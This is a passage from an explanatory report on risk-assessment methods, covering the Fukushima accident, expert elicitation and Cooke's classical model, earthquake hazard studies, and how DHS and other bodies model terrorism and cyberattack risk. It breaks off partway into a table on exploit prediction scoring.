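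The accident also lasted longer than analysts usually allow for. Simulations typically stop 48 to 72 hours after the first failure, but the fuel in Unit 2 was not damaged until after 72 hours, and outside power took more than nine days to return. In the meantime, workers ran control-room instruments on car batteries and pumped in seawater with fire engines. This kind of improvisation is hard to model, and so is the confusion that accompanied it. For example, preparations for a visit by the prime minister delayed the use of fire trucks from outside the plant.

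Siu, Compton and colleagues also warn against the simple fix of assuming that any flood above a certain height destroys the core. An analyst who assumes this will overvalue higher sea walls and undervalue watertight doors, early warnings and repairs. The assumption also hides the danger from smaller floods. At Onagawa, another Japanese plant, the same tsunami stayed below the level of the site but still got past a barrier and caused significant flooding.

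### The tsunami warnings

Experts had described the tsunami danger at Fukushima Daiichi in prose. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that researchers had documented earlier waves of more than 10 metres in the area. This evidence emerged in the 1980s, after construction had begun in the 1960s. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and Japan's nuclear regulator both disregarded it. When later work raised the estimated height of a possible tsunami, TEPCO took no interim precautions and the regulator did not require prompt action. Many people in the Japanese nuclear industry believed that robust design would protect the plants.

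Experts had therefore identified a danger that the model left out, but their narrative warning did not lead to action. A number might have made the warning harder to set aside. Suppose geologists had expected a wave high enough to flood the generators once in 1,000 years, give or take a factor of ten. Even the lowest frequency in that range, once in 10,000 years, would have equalled the highest total risk in Siu and colleagues' survey of American reactors. TEPCO could still have disputed the estimate, as the two sides did with the Space Shuttle's boosters, but it would have had to explain why the total should exclude a danger of that size.

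Hindsight makes the warnings look more useful than they may have seemed at the time. People remember them because the tsunami came. A fair test of expert narrative would also count the warnings about other plants where nothing happened, but these studies include no such count. The failure was also partly institutional. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that the regulator was too close to the companies it regulated, and such a regulator might have ignored a probability estimate too.

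### Japan's low estimates since 2011

Since December 2013, Japan has required operators to publish a new probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) every five years. The PRAs for restarted pressurised-water reactors now cover earthquakes and tsunamis. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for 11 of these reactors with those for 26 American reactors of the same type and generation. To make the comparison fair, it includes only accidents that start inside the plant during normal operation, and excludes internal floods where possible.

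The estimated rate of core-damage accidents averaged about 1 in 400,000 reactor-years for the Japanese reactors and 1 in 42,000 for the American ones. Some of the Japanese plants, all older designs, reported estimates as low as those for new American designs. Narukawa and colleagues do not believe that the Japanese plants are really ten times safer.

The study used public documents to look for reasons why the American risk estimates were higher than the Japanese ones. Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for several important components, including emergency generators and some pumps, with a tenfold difference in some cases. Power failures contribute more to the risk at many American plants, but the American estimates would still be higher without them. Some Japanese plants switch automatically to recycling spilled cooling water, which gives operators less chance to make a mistake, but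 some American plants also do this. The study did not rerun any model with different data, so it could not determine how much each factor contributed. It also lacked the information to compare how the two countries treat human error and common-cause failures.

Japanese operators added safety equipment after Fukushima. One earlier assessment found that a separate emergency facility roughly halved the core damage frequency, and that other new equipment had a similar effect. Together they might explain a fourfold reduction, if the two effects multiply. But many of the plants had reported lower risks in 2004, before they had this equipment, than they did afterward. This is strong evidence that the earlier models were too optimistic.

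Apostolakis has described a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan, referring to the figure of one in a million. Narukawa and colleagues worry that operators could use low risk estimates to argue that no further improvements are needed. Another 40 accident-free years at all 11 reactors would provide almost no evidence for or against such estimates.

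## Turning expert judgement into numbers, 1980–2026

Analysts can take a pump's failure rate from plant records, but someone has to estimate how often operators will make mistakes in a control room that nobody has built yet. Most steps in a model of an entirely new technology, including the AI risk models of 2025 and 2026, depend on such estimates. Analysts therefore often have to choose between asking experts for probabilities to put into a model and asking them for prose.

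Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on decades of running elicitation interviews, Morgan gives evidence that words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Senior scientists on a committee that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000 among members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

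### Interviewing an expert

The analyst first chooses the experts. Morgan looks for people who together hold every major view in the field, rather than a representative sample. A panel of five might include someone whose theory only 2 per cent of researchers accept, so the panel's average can differ from the field's.

The analyst then has to define each quantity. Experts can give a number in answer to "If the crew tried to start this pump 1,000 times, how many attempts would fail?" but not to "How reliable is the pump?" *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* likewise recommends asking about things that experts might observe directly. The question also has to state the conditions, such as whether the pump has been standing in floodwater.

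Morgan gives the example of interviewing a colleague who often drives to the airport. The colleague first says the drive could take 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks if it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan next asks for the minimum, then for the probability of particular times. The colleague gives a 98 per cent chance of arriving within 60 minutes and a 65 per cent chance of needing more than 40. A straight line between those two points implies that about half of all drives take longer than 45 minutes, the colleague's original maximum.

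Morgan asks experts for their best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to set their limits too close to it. He also brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can mention results that contradict an answer. Some experts have forgotten those results and change their estimates. More often they know the work but distrust it, perhaps because they doubt how another group calibrated its instruments. A good elicitation therefore records the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

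Combining the experts' answers is difficult because a simple average can misrepresent them. If one expert expects 1 to 3 failures and another expects 7 to 9, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 4 to 6, which both experts think unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both original ranges plausible. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that averaging the ends produced ranges that failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of 33 studies.

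*Reference Case Methods* reviewed the options and ran its own experiments, but found a lack of empirical support for recommendations on almost every choice of method.

### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who gave which answer. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts can revise theirs over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate, but the answers may converge because people want to agree rather than because they have learned anything.

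The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds open discussion. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate, then sees the others' estimates and discusses them with the group. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these. The experts do not have to agree. They use the discussion to share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question differently.

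*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays, found that discussion made experts less certain, so discussion need not make them overconfident.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a different approach in 1988. Their classical model tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the model as a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

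| Method | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback over several rounds | Usually the median or average of the last round |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Usually an equal-weight average |
| Classical model | Not essential to the method | Average weighted by test scores |

Analysts can combine these methods, for instance by using test questions to weight the second round of an IDEA exercise.

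### Scoring three experts

In the classical model, the test questions come from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. Engineers might estimate how many emergency pumps failed to start at one plant last year. For each question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should see a 5 per cent chance that the true answer is below the low value, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle value, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the high value.

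These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. Suppose three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and that they all choose 50 as the middle value every time and differ only in the width of their ranges.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from low to high value | 30–70 | 40–60 | 45–55 |
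| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The calibration score measures how surprising an expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. If *p* is the share of answers expected in an interval, *s* the share actually found there and *N* the number of questions, the gap between the two is:

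D = 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

For expert B the gap is 20 × [0.4 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45)], or about 6.2. By the usual chi-squared approximation, a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least that large about 10 per cent of the time, so B scores 0.10. Expert C's ranges missed six answers out of ten when they should have missed one, which makes the gap about 15. By the same approximation, a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least that large about twice in 1,000 tests.

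The information score rewards narrow ranges. If *r* is the share of the whole scale that an interval covers, the score is:

I = Σ p ln(p ÷ r)

B's four intervals cover 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent of the scale, so B's score is 0.1 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.15. An expert who spread the probability evenly over the scale would score zero.

The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, here 0.05. In practice, software often picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Experts cannot raise their weight just by sounding precise, because calibration affects the product far more than information does. C's information score is three times A's, but A's calibration score is more than 400 times C's.

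After the test questions, the analyst asks the experts for the chance that more than 20 in 100 operators would misread the new control panel. A says 30 per cent, B says 10 and C says 1. Weighting their answers equally gives 14 per cent, while weighting them by test score gives 26 per cent. The second figure is a better estimate only if skill on the test questions carries over to control panels.

### Do the test scores help?

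Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies that bodies such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned between 2006 and early 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 test questions. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* (2018) that fewer than a third of the experts were well calibrated.

Weighting experts by score beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the results. That comparison favours score weighting, because the weights were fitted to those answers. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using about 80 per cent of each panel's questions and judged the forecasts on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 when two of ten questions are held back.

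Score-based weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies in this fairer test. If the two methods were equally good, so many wins would occur about once in 1,000 times. The combined score averaged 1.44 times that of equal weights, down from 3.4 times in the earlier comparison. Across studies, it ranged from less than half the equal-weight score to more than seven times it.

Score-based weights outperformed equal weights only because they gave narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, they were twice as informative as equal weights, but their calibration score was only 75 per cent as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since the best expert on a typical panel had a calibration score hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst. But a regulator who mainly fears failing to anticipate a rare accident might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated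 ranges that equal weights give. Equal weights also need no test questions, which take time to find.

Earlier critics had found even less benefit. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen held back one question at a time and found that score-based weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

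Cooke replied that holding back one question at a time is biased against the method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50 per cent. If the analyst holds back one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for tails drops to 32 per cent, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was held back. Holding back a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way.

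This objection is sound, and holding back several questions reduces the problem. However, Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the main study in its favour, so an independent replication would be valuable. The most important test is how well the experts answered the real questions, but neither side can usually run it, because analysts turn to elicitation when the true answers are unavailable. Engineers who know how often existing pumps fail may have no special insight into a reactor that works on a different principle.

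### Two earthquake studies, two answers

In the 1980s the US Geological Survey warned that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Large earthquakes are so rare there that nobody could calculate the danger to nuclear plants from records alone, so two organisations asked experts: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body. Each produced hazard curves, which show how often the shaking at a site is expected to exceed a given strength.

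The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger. But Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude, according to a review published by the National Academies Press. Someone could have used either study to decide which plant to strengthen first, but the choice of study could have changed whether they judged a plant safe enough.

The medians were much closer than the averages, because a single high estimate can dominate an average. Suppose four experts expect damaging shaking once in 100,000 years and a fifth expects it once in 1,000. The median is once in 100,000 years, but the average rate is about once in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 per cent of it. The U.S. Department of Energy (1992) noted that one of Livermore's experts on ground motion could similarly dominate the top of the laboratory's range. It suspected that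 EPRI had understated the uncertainty by using only three models of ground motion.

Livermore's first inquiry found that the studies had used different ground-motion models and different minimum earthquake sizes, and that only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. The National Academies reviewers pointed out that these differences did not explain why competent scientists with similar data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the gap to how the studies had questioned their experts. Once the researchers took this into account, the averages differed only by small factors.

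Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, were less sure that anyone had fully explained the gap, but agreed that procedure contributed more to it than geology did. They found that experts in past studies had spent too little time debating face to face and often had not seen what their answers implied. For example, an expert might estimate two parameters of an earthquake model separately, without checking how often the resulting model produced a large earthquake. Some experts also defended their own theories instead of weighing all of them. Analysts then gave everyone equal weight, which could produce a result that even the outlying expert did not think represented the field.

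Budnitz and colleagues proposed that a facilitator lead the panel through structured debates. Each expert first evaluates all the theories, then estimates how the whole informed community would divide its confidence among them. In trial workshops, experts disagreed about which model they would choose if limited to one, but assigned very similar weights across the full set.

The facilitator can also reduce an outlier's weight if equal weights would misrepresent the community. This stops one poorly supported opinion from determining the result, but the community can be wrong. Before 2011, a panel that accurately represented opinion in Japan's nuclear industry might have given little weight to researchers who warned of large tsunamis. Cooke's test scores do not depend on how popular an expert's view is, but they would help in such a case only if the test questions related to tsunamis.

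### Limits of expert knowledge

Later records have occasionally shown how accurate experts' estimates were. Early reactor models used expert judgement to estimate how often initiating events would occur. These are the first failures that can start an accident, such as a loss of outside power. Siu and colleagues report that the estimates were higher than later statistics. Plant improvements may explain some of the difference, but the estimates show that experts do not always underestimate the risks of a new technology. The models' failure rates for individual components, which came from operating experience, generally agreed with the later statistics.

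Morgan worries most that experts give ranges that are too narrow. In 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, people gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2 per cent of the time, and Morgan found them overconfident throughout. Even physicists who combine careful measurements make this mistake. For more than two decades, the published range for the speed of light did not include the value scientists accept today.

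Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's answer separately. An average of experts who hold different theories may represent nobody's view, and using averages as inputs to a model can also distort its result. Suppose an accident requires two safeguards to fail. One expert gives each a 0.1 chance of failing, and another gives each 0.001. Their estimates for the accident are 0.01 and 0.000001, which average about 0.005. If the analyst instead averages the experts' figures for each safeguard and then multiplies, the result is about 0.0026, which is roughly half as high and hides the 10,000-fold difference between the experts' estimates.

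Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) calls elicited probabilities a valuable addition to other evidence. Morgan thinks they are most useful when a decision cannot wait for further research, but warns against using them as a cheap replacement for that research.

They also require experts who can predict the outcome in question, and people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to make such predictions. Morgan becomes more doubtful as questions move away from well-tested science and towards how people and societies will behave. An engineer may have good grounds for estimating how long a pump will run in hot steam, but it is much less clear that anyone has them for estimating how often someone will try to sabotage it.

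## Terrorism and cyberattack models, 2002–2026

A saboteur, unlike a worn valve, can look for a plant's weakest point and wait for the right moment to strike. Norman Rasmussen, who directed the Reactor Safety Study, warned in 1976 that the study had treated failures as random, which would be wrong for deliberate acts. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quotes his warning.

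After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Brown and Cox (2011) write in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that Congress urged DHS to assess the new risks with the help of the national laboratories, which proposed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

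The department divided risk into three factors, which many of its analysts simply multiplied:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the resulting loss. If a bridge has a 1 in 100 chance of being attacked this year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a collapse would cost $400 million, the risk is $2 million a year.

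The formula works well for floods. The threat is how often the river reaches a given height, and the vulnerability is the chance that the levee then fails. Engineers can estimate both from records and physics, and a weak levee does not make the river more likely to rise. The Council judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, although even mature assessments of this kind are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10.

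Attackers do respond to weakness, which links the factors. Suppose that a site is vulnerable half the time, that attackers can tell when, and that they strike only then. A successful attack costs 100. An analyst who looks at the averages sees a threat of 0.5 and a vulnerability of 0.5:

0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25

But every attack succeeds, because the attackers never strike at any other time. The true expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 100, or 50.

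Such errors can also put sites in the wrong order. Suppose a second site has a threat of 0.6 and a vulnerability of 0.6, and its attackers cannot tell when it is weak. The formula correctly puts its expected loss at 36. But it ranks this site above the first, which scores 25 and has an actual expected loss of 50. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that problems with the formula could misdirect spending on protection.

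An analyst can correct the first calculation by estimating vulnerability at the moments when attackers would choose to strike. The Council accepted that this is possible in principle, but saw a harder problem in feedback, where a change to one factor alters the others. Suppose terrorists are certain to attack one of two railway stations, with a 0.8 chance of success at the first and 0.6 at the second, and that a successful attack on either would cause a loss of 100. They choose the first, so the expected loss is 80. New barriers then cut the first station's vulnerability to 0.2. If the analyst leaves the threat estimates unchanged, the calculated expected loss falls to 20. But the terrorists switch to the second station, so the actual expected loss falls only to 60.

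Agencies often left out the factors that were hard to estimate. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the DHS, awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008, over half of it through programmes that used some risk analysis. It had too few staff to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for everyone. In most programmes it gave threat a weight of 20 per cent and consequence, which depended mainly on population, a weight of 80 per cent. The Council concluded that the agency was using population as a rough substitute for risk, and advised it to say so.

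Other offices reported far more precision than they had. In an example using made-up data for part of central Chicago, DHS staff calculated a security index of 52.48 before improvements and 68.78 after, and called the change "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The Council could not tell whether this meant 31 per cent fewer expected deaths, 31 per cent lower losses or something else. If each index could be wrong by 20 per cent, the first might be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the result.

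The Council also found a case where modelling had helped. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was worried about a bomb at one of its sites. A computer simulation showed that the damage could be worse than its engineers had judged by intuition. Analysts then compared several combinations of reinforcement and security measures, and the authority chose one it could afford. This part of the problem suited a model because the physics of an explosion does not depend on what the bomber knows. The wider software package had much weaker support. Its makers had checked only whether its results surprised experts, and had adjusted the package when they did.

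### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years, to guide spending on defence. The DHS completed the first in 2006, ranking 28 disease-causing agents by risk. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains the method and notes that the department credited reactor safety studies as its basis.

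The analysts used an event tree with 17 stages, which began with the terrorists' decision to attack and ended with the authorities' detection of the release. At five stages the defenders had a chance to stop or detect the attack. At the other 12 the terrorists made a choice, such as which of eight kinds of target to attack. The analysts treated these choices as random events, like the failure of a pump, and asked experts how likely each one was.

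A full tree for one agent needed at least 5,448 probabilities and could have up to 350 million paths. Many paths ended early, for example because the authorities intercepted the terrorists, and the largest tree the department reported had 192,928 scenarios. The experts gave a range for each probability. A computer drew values from these ranges 500 times, each time combining the probability of every path with an estimate of the deaths it would cause.

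The department then divided every agent's result by the same undisclosed number, so that the average risks added up to 1. If one agent were expected to kill 900 people and another 100, their scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. Two agents expected to kill nine people and one person would get the same scores. A reader could see which agent ranked higher but could not tell whether either justified the cost of a vaccine.

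The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised the government not to base decisions on it until the department had corrected its faults. The reviewers found mathematical errors and a model of disease spread that required data nobody had. They also thought the experts' ranges were unnecessary, because the expected number of deaths is the same whether an expert gives a choice a 20 per cent chance or considers 10 and 30 per cent equally likely.

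They objected mainly to asking experts how likely each terrorist choice was. They wanted the probability of an attacker's choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". According to the report from the National Academies Press, the probability of a choice in the 2006 assessment did not depend on how much harm the attack could do, although terrorists might choose an attack because of that harm.

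Five of the reviewers, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), argued more bluntly in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, that the same method would have dismissed the danger of the 11 September attacks. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is only partly convincing, because any one detailed scenario *should* have a small probability, and an event tree adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios. A thousand paths that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance add up to 1 in 100. The stronger objection is that terrorists look for the path that works best, so an analyst who spreads the probability over many paths may give that one far too little.

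The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys vaccines and drugs for use after a biological attack, was one of the assessment's main intended users, but it declined to rely on either the 2006 version or its 2008 successor. It had received a document without the software or underlying data, so its staff could not change an assumption and see how the results changed. For instance, they wanted to group all attacks whose victims would need help breathing, because the same equipment would serve for all of them. They told the Council's second committee that modelling mattered less to them than bringing key people together to think through a particular threat from the attacker's side. A DHS official said that other users, including the Department of Defense, were satisfied.

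This is rare evidence of officials preferring expert discussion to a large model, but it does not show that discussion would have given better answers. They also complained that they lacked access to the model's data and intermediate results, which they said would have let them make much better decisions.

The Department of Homeland Security (2008) wrote a technical response to a draft of the first review and later said it was acting on most of the recommendations. In 2010, the second committee called these changes incremental and still had serious doubts about the assessment. Except for the natural disaster models, the National Research Council found none of the department's risk methods it examined adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability.

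### Can experts estimate an attacker's choice?

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They thought expected losses were a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, though they did not expect any single method to be enough. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the person giving them knows. On this view, an expert judging whether terrorists will attack a port is doing the same kind of thing as an engineer judging whether a pump will fail.

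Brown and Cox replied that terrorists, unlike pumps, can learn what a risk assessment says and change their behavior. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the terrorists find out. They avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because those seem unlikely to work. They choose the third, so the attacks that the experts ranked highest never happen. Other terrorists might trust the experts' view of which attack would be most likely to succeed, and choose that one. The experts' top prediction would then come true even if they had picked it at random.

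Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both problems, so Brown and Cox gave another example in which the terrorists never see it. The terrorists can attack port A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or port B, with a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defenders can spend their whole budget on one port, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths at either port to 200,000.

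Before choosing a target, the terrorists may be able to investigate port B, which looks like the obvious choice, and learn whether an attack there would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case they attack B and succeed. Otherwise they try A. The chance that they try A and succeed is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. The table gives the expected deaths.

| Defence | Terrorists cannot investigate B | Terrorists can investigate B |
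|---|---|---|
| Everything at B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only B is better if the terrorists cannot investigate it, and splitting the budget is better if they can. Experts who know every fact about the ports could still recommend the wrong defence if they did not consider what the terrorists might find out.

Brown and Cox also concluded that the risk is lowest when terrorists can investigate both ports, because they will then sometimes call off the attack. This does not follow, because a successful attack becomes more likely. Terrorists who can investigate neither port always attack and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while those who can investigate both attack only 72 per cent of the time but always succeed.

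Their other main example concerns past attacks. Suppose the defenders have the totals in the bottom row of this table, and only the terrorists know which attacks elite members carried out.

| Attackers | Success rate of type A attacks | Success rate of type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

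For both groups, type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks. They look less effective in the totals only because ordinary members carried out nearly all of them. If the defenders strengthen protection against type A and the terrorists switch to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. The second point is logically correct, but toy examples cannot show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice.

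The port example is more compatible with Ezell's view than Brown and Cox allow. An expert who is unsure whether the terrorists can investigate port B can assign a probability to that too. Splitting the budget then gives fewer expected deaths than protecting only B if that probability is above 62.5 per cent, and more if it is below. So ordinary probabilities can handle the problem, provided someone considers what the attackers might learn. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this, but object to replacing the modelling with a single guess at how likely each attack is.

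They disagree more deeply about what to do when nobody can justify a figure for the terrorists' knowledge. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities consistent with what the defenders know and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. In the example, they would split the budget, because the worst result of splitting it is 144,000 expected deaths, against 180,000 for protecting only B. This guards against ignorance, but if the terrorists turn out to be unable to investigate, splitting the budget doubles the expected deaths.

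Ezell also pointed to a US military research programme for predicting political crises, which aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation showing that such accuracy could mean little. If a war begins once and ends once in 100 months, a model that always predicts no change from the previous month will be right 98 times but miss both the start and the end of the war.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

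The Council's 2008 review proposed three replacements for experts' guesses about terrorists' choices. In each, analysts specify what the attackers want and can do, then calculate which attack would serve them best.

The simplest is a decision tree. It looks like an event tree, but at some branches a person chooses what happens, and at others the outcome is random. The analyst works backwards from the outcomes. Suppose terrorists want to cause as much damage as possible. One attack has a 20 per cent chance of success and would cause 100 units of damage if it succeeded. Another has a 70 per cent chance and would cause 40 units. The expected damage is 20 for the first and 28 for the second, so in the model they choose the second. If new defences cut the second attack's chance of success to 40 per cent, its expected damage falls to 16 and they switch to the first.

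The second proposal has three levels. The defenders invest, the attackers see this and choose the most damaging attack, and the defenders then limit the harm with whatever they have left. In symbols, where *d* is the investment, *a* the attack, *r* the response and *L* the loss, the defenders look for:

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *r* of L(d, a, r)

Suppose that an attack on a city's larger power station would cause a loss of 100, and one on its smaller station a loss of 60. Guards at the larger station would cut the loss there to 20, so the attackers would choose the smaller one and cause a loss of 60. For the same money, the city could buy mobile generators that would halve the loss at either station. The attackers would then choose the larger station and cause a loss of 50, so the generators are the better purchase. The city can reach this answer without estimating how likely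 either attack is. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox describing a two-level version, without the final response.

The third proposal uses game theory, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, and treats the consequences of each choice as uncertain. The 2010 committee added the option of updating the probability of an attack as analysts observe potential attackers' actions.

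Students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown taught, had applied attacker–defender models and similar techniques to more than 100 networks, including power grids and railways. This shows that the models are practical, but not that real terrorists behave as the models predict. Attackers may care more about a famous target than about the number of deaths, or may not notice the weakest point. Brown was also a member of the 2008 committee, so its criticism of the department and his later paper are not independent judgements.

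### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact, instead of a large model or free prose. According to Brown and Cox, the DHS required grant applicants to submit matrices of threat against consequence. A matrix needs only rough categories, so it seems to avoid false precision.

In a second paper from 2008, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox showed that a matrix can still rank risks worse than chance would. A simple matrix might have two levels for likelihood and two for loss, with likelihoods above 50 per cent and losses above $50 million counted as high. Risks that are high on both are rated "high", those that are low on both are rated "low", and the rest are rated "medium".

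| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer failure | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| Warehouse fire | 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |

The matrix ranks the computer failure above the fire, although the fire's expected loss is more than twice as large. For both risks, the likelihood (as a fraction) and the loss (in hundreds of millions of dollars) add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low risk in this group would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

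The result requires likely events to be less harmful and harmful events to be less likely, which is common among real hazards. Some matrices are still useful. In this grid, every "high" risk has an expected loss above $25 million and every "low" risk has one below that, so the matrix always ranks those two groups correctly. It is least reliable for the risks in between, where managers are most likely to need help. When rough figures are available, managers can multiply likelihood by loss instead, which anyone able to place a risk on the grid can usually do.

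### Cyberattacks

Cybercriminals adapt as terrorists do, but they attack so often that analysts have far more data. The best-known method for estimating a company's losses from cyberattacks is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which splits risk into how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls FAIR the most mature attempt to measure cyber risk as an insurer would.

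Suppose criminals try to enter a company's payroll system 20 times a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The company can expect to lose $200,000 a year. In practice the analyst gives each factor a range, as in a reactor model, and the result is a distribution of annual losses. A finance director can use it to find, say, the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year.

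The factors are much the same as in the DHS formula and can be linked in the same way. Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler models of this type treat them as independent or only weakly related. Suppose that half of the 20 attempts come from amateurs, who succeed 1 per cent of the time and cost the company $50,000 when they do. The other half come from professionals, who succeed 9 per cent of the time and cost it $350,000. The averages of the two groups are still 5 per cent and $200,000, but the expected loss is now $320,000, 60 per cent higher.

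Researchers would need forecasts from many companies, and records of what each then lost, to test whether FAIR predicts losses. Companies rarely publish either, so there is little public evidence on FAIR's accuracy. FAIR may still help a company compare two security products, since many errors would affect both estimates alike. Jackson and colleagues add that such methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly, which is a weakness when modelling attacks that use AI.

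Analysts have much better evidence on the narrower question of which software flaws attackers will use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, but does not estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model fitted to records of past attacks, estimates each day the probability that attackers will exploit each published flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, the international association of security teams that publishes the EPSS scores, used attacks detected in October 2023 to compare two rules for choosing which flaws to fix.

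| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that went to exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
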